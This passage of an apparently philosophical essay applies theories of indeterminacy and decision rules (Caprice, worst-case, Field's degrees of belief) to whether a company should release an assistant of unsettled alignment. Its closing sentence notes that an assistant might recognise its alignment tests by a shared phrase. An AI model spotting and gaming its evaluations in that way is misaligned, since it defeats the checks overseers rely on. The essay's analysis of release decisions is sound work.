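which is positive when *p* is above 1000/1010, or about 0.990. At a credence of 0.995, delivery is worth 4.95. With a perfect test, the company would deliver only if the assistant passed, and could expect 0.995 · 10 = 9.95. It should therefore pay up to 5 for the test. At a credence of 0.98 the company would otherwise hold back, so the test is worth up to 9.8.

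Suppose the company knows all the relevant facts, and those facts leave both H and A open. A perfect test would add no information, so it is worth 0 however much is at stake. Williams observes that gathering evidence seems out of place once you know there is no fact to find. But a useless test does not show that there is no fact. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, gives the example of details inside a black hole, which are facts even if nobody could ever check them.

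Further training can still be worth paying for, because it changes the facts. If it were certain to produce a model that was aligned on every admissible attribution, a company that would otherwise hold back should pay up to 10 for it. Suppose instead that it succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise produces a determinately misaligned model. It is then worth up to 8 if the company can recognise a failure. If the company can't, delivering the new model is worth

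0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 1000 = −192

so the company should hold back, and the training has gained it nothing. A test that was worthless for the original model, because there was nothing to discover, can be essential for the retrained one.

### How confident can one be in an unsettled claim?

A company that accepts that the matter is unsettled may wonder whether it can still be 99.5% confident that the assistant is aligned. On Field's account, it can't. He starts from an ordinary probability function *P* and defines a person's degree of belief in a claim as the probability that the claim is determinately true:

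*Q*(A) = *P*(determinately A)

Let *q*₊ be the probability that the assistant is determinately aligned, *q*₋ the probability that it is determinately not aligned, and *q*₀ the probability that the matter is unsettled. These add up to 1, so

*Q*(aligned) + *Q*(not aligned) = *q*₊ + *q*₋ = 1 − *q*₀

For Field, to treat a question as unsettled is to have degrees of belief in its two possible answers that add up to less than 1. A company that is sure it is unsettled whether its assistant is aligned has zero confidence that the assistant is aligned and zero confidence that it isn't. The company is still certain that the assistant is either aligned or not, since that is a truth of logic. Someone who is merely ignorant might be 50% confident of each answer.

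This fits Fine's view well, but it doesn't settle what the company should do. Weighting the payoffs by these degrees of belief gives delivery a value of 0 · 10 + 0 · (−1000) = 0, the same as holding back. The result would still be 0 if the possible loss were a million. Field proposes an account of belief, and a company that accepted it would need a different rule for acting.

Other theories allow ordinary probabilities. Epistemicists, who take the claim to be simply true or false, can accept a credence of 0.995, and Barnes and Williams's theory also allows one. The company could then value delivery at 4.95, as before, but it still shouldn't pay for a test, because on either view no test could reveal the answer.

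In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams considers the theory he developed with Barnes the most promising way to treat unsettledness as ordinary uncertainty. Barnes and Ross Cameron have applied the theory to the future. If it is unsettled whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains, you can still be 10% confident that they will, and a weather forecast can supply the number. It is much harder to say why 0.995 would be the right number for H when all the facts about the assistant fit A equally well.

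The philosopher Ruth Chang has described how a small improvement to one option usually doesn't settle a hard choice, which is another reason not to use a single number. Someone torn between giving to an arts charity and giving to a homeless charity is usually still torn after one of them gains an extra penny. If the two options had been tied in expected value, the penny would have broken the tie. Similarly, a slightly higher fee is unlikely to settle the matter for directors who can't tell whether delivery would keep their word.

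In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams represents this state of mind with a set of credences instead of a single one. For the assistant, the set contains a credence of 1 that it is aligned, which is appropriate if its goal is H, and a credence of 0, which is appropriate if its goal is A. The directors can't calculate expected value from this set in the usual way, so they need another rule for choosing.

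### Caprice, compromise and the worst case

Williams tests such rules on a man called Alpha, who cares only about his own future. Alpha is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it is unsettled whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. A broker offers to turn $100 of Alpha's money into thousands for Omega. If Alpha is Omega, he should invest, and if he isn't, he should spend the money on parties now.

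Williams starts from a rule called Caprice, a name that comes from Brian Weatherson. It permits any option that is best on at least one way of settling the matter, so Alpha may invest or refuse. The hospital's supplier may likewise deliver the assistant, which is best if the goal is H, or hold it back, which is best if the goal is A.

Caprice ignores how much is at stake. It would permit delivery even if the company stood to lose a million if delivering broke the promise and to gain only a penny if it didn't. A defender can say that this follows from the question being unsettled, because the company doesn't face a small chance of a breach that it could weigh against a likely gain. Still, few directors would want to tell a hospital that they had ignored the size of the possible wrong.

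The rule also forbids compromises. Suppose that the company could run a trial on one ward:

| Option | Value if H | Value if A |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver to the whole hospital | 10 | −1000 |
| Run a trial on one ward | 4 | −5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

A company with an ordinary credence between about 0.556 and 0.994 that the assistant is aligned should choose the trial. Caprice rules out the trial because it is not the best option on H or on A. Williams accepts this consequence, writing that action under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise". In his medical example, if it is unsettled whether a patient is still alive, doctors may give the excellent, expensive treatment or none, but not the cheap, mediocre one.

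A more permissive rule would allow the trial. *Summary*, a forum post about Andreas Mogensen's paper "Maximal Cluelessness", calls it the maximality rule, and it permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value according to every probability function in your set. Full delivery beats the trial only on H, and holding back beats it only on A, so nothing beats it on both. Mogensen discusses deep uncertainty about the effects of giving to charity, but the rule works the same way here. Adding intermediate credences such as 0.9 to the set would also permit the trial under Caprice. Williams thinks this would be ad hoc for unsettledness, presumably because no way of settling the matter makes 0.9 the right credence.

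The ban on compromise hampers AI developers less than it seems to. They usually run trials to find out how a model behaves or to limit the harm if it behaves badly, and ordinary probabilities apply to both. Caprice would forbid a trial only if the directors already knew everything relevant about the assistant's conduct and wanted, in effect, to break a smaller part of their promise.

Caprice doesn't determine which of the permitted options to take. Williams suggests choosing at random, with the chance of each option matching the share of admissible attributions that favour it. He distinguishes this from deciding to toss a coin. Tossing a fair coin between delivering and holding back is worth 5 on H, where delivery is worth 10, and −500 on A, where holding back is worth 0. Caprice forbids the toss because it is not the best option on either H or A. Perhaps one person can just find that they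 have picked an option, but a board that votes and keeps minutes would struggle to choose at random without something like a coin.

#### Changing course later

If we apply Caprice to each choice separately, it can permit a series of choices that makes the company worse off whatever the assistant's goal is. Suppose the company treats the goal as H and pays a contractor 2 to prepare the hospital's computers. A week later it treats the goal as A and cancels the delivery. Caprice permits both choices, but the company has lost 2 whether the goal is H or A.

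To prevent this, Williams proposes keeping a list of the attributions that are still in play. After each choice, the company strikes off the attributions on which that choice was not best, and its next choice must be best on one of those that remain. Once the company has paid the contractor in order to deliver, only H remains, so it must go ahead. (New evidence against H would presumably cancel this commitment.)

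Williams says the list could be just a way to keep the company's actions consistent, or the company could really be making up its mind, so that it now believes the assistant's goal is H. He finds the second idea attractive but admits that the resulting belief is arbitrary and groundless. A developer shouldn't put such a belief in a system card, because readers would take it for a finding about the model.

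The philosopher Sarah Moss objects to constraints of this kind on later choices. She compares acting on a set of credences to facing a moral dilemma, in which someone torn between two duties can choose one and later change their mind without being irrational. On her view, people act on a precise credence that they identify with at the time, even though their evidence doesn't require it. A board that identified with a credence of 0.995 would deliver the assistant. If it later came to identify with 0.98, delivery would be worth −10.2, and the board could cancel, accepting the loss of the fee. This describes quite well how people make hard decisions. It works less well for public assurances, because outsiders can't check which credence a board identifies with, and in an unsettled case nothing makes 0.995 more accurate than 0.98.

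Adam Elga raised a different problem, which arises when the decision can be postponed. Suppose the hospital will pay the company 1 to wait a month before deciding, and the directors know that they will then pick at random with equal odds. On H, waiting is worth 0.5 · 10 + 1 = 6, and delivering now is worth 10. On A, waiting is worth 0.5 · (−1000) + 1 = −499, and holding back now is worth 0. Waiting is best on neither, so Caprice forbids it, even though the directors could wait, do whatever they would have done today, and be better off by 1. One of Williams's solutions is to assume, when evaluating an option on H, that the directors will later do what is best on H, and likewise for A. Waiting is then worth 11 on H and 1 on A, so it is the best option on both.

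#### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted a filter like Caprice but added that, among the options it permits, one should choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1000 if the company delivers the assistant and 0 if it holds the assistant back, so under this rule it should hold the assistant back. This matches the strict release policy, and it makes sense if the company couldn't repair a broken promise. Williams suggests that Levi's rule might describe how to avoid being reckless, even if a reckless option is still permissible in a weaker sense.

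But under the worst-case rule only the worst outcomes count, so the company would hold the assistant back even if delivery were worth 1,000 on H and −1 on A. The result also depends heavily on which attributions count as admissible, because a single absurd goal in the set could block every release. The company also has to count any harm from holding back. If the hospital would otherwise use an older assistant that makes dangerous mistakes, holding back isn't worth 0.

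### When it is unsettled what one ought to do

So far the company has always been free to do nothing. Suppose instead that it has promised to deliver the assistant by Friday if the assistant is aligned, and not to deliver it otherwise. The company ought to deliver the assistant if its goal is H and ought not to if its goal is A. Since it is unsettled which goal the assistant has, it is also unsettled what the company ought to do.

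For someone who believes in truth-value gaps, it is true neither that delivering is permissible nor that holding back is permissible. The rule "do only what it is true that you may do" therefore forbids both, so the company can't obey it. Williams concludes that believers in gaps should instead adopt the rule "do anything unless it is true that you may not", which allows both.

He then raises a problem for this rule. You have promised to bring the bower bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a fork whose color is on the border between blue and green. It is not true that bringing the fork would break your promise, so the rule allows it, but surely you should bring the spoon. If the choice is instead between the fork and a red knife, a rule that allowed an act only when it is true that the act is permissible would forbid both, although the fork is plainly the better choice.

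The same thing can happen with models. Suppose the company could keep its promise to the hospital by supplying an older assistant that is aligned on every admissible attribution, while its new one is in the gap. Under a policy of releasing a model unless it is misaligned, the two are equally acceptable. Caprice doesn't rule out the new one either, because on H supplying either assistant would keep the promise, so the new one is tied for best.

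Williams shows that people who think truth comes in degrees can handle these cases by choosing the option for which "this is permissible" has the highest degree of truth. This puts the spoon ahead of the fork and the fork ahead of the knife. A company that used this rule would need weights for its admissible attributions, which are hard to choose. It can get the same results without weights by rejecting any option when another is at least as good on every admissible attribution and better on some. The older assistant keeps the promise on both H and A, and the new one only on H, so the company should supply the older one. If the new one's only rival were determinately misaligned, the company should prefer the new one. This principle doesn't settle the choice when each of two options is better on a different attribution, as with delivering by Friday and holding back.

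### If nobody knows whether the goal is unknown or unsettled

Developers will seldom be sure which situation they are in. Suppose the company gives a probability of 0.950 that the assistant is determinately aligned, 0.004 that it is determinately misaligned, and 0.046 that the matter is unsettled. On Field's account, the company's degree of belief that the assistant is aligned is 0.950, and its degree of belief that it isn't is 0.004. These sum to 0.046 less than 1 because there may be no answer.

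To choose, the company can use a suggestion in a footnote by Williams. For each way of settling what is unsettled, apply the usual rule for ordinary uncertainty, and only then compare the results. With the original payoffs and the simple choice between delivering and holding back, this gives:

| If the unsettled part counts as | Probability of "aligned" | Value of delivery | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
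| Aligned | 0.996 | 5.96 | Deliver |
| Misaligned | 0.950 | −40.5 | Hold back |

Caprice permits either releasing the model or holding it back, and the worst-case rule requires holding it back. So even a probability of less than 5% that it is unsettled whether the model is aligned can change the decision.

An investigation is worthwhile here because it may show that the question has an answer. If it could establish with certainty whether the assistant was determinately aligned, determinately misaligned or neither, it would be worth up to 4 on the first row and up to 9.5 on the second. A finding of "neither" would also be useful, since the company could stop testing and consider retraining.

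Real tests don't return that verdict. They are merely inconclusive, which could mean that there is nothing to find or that the test missed it. Suppose each test would find a settled answer 80% of the time. After one inconclusive test, the probability that the matter is unsettled rises from 0.046 to

0.046 / (0.046 + 0.954 · 0.2) ≈ 0.19

After two it is about 0.55, and after three about 0.86. At some point, retraining becomes a better use of the company's money than another test. The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, which they won't if the assistant recognises all of them by the same phrase.
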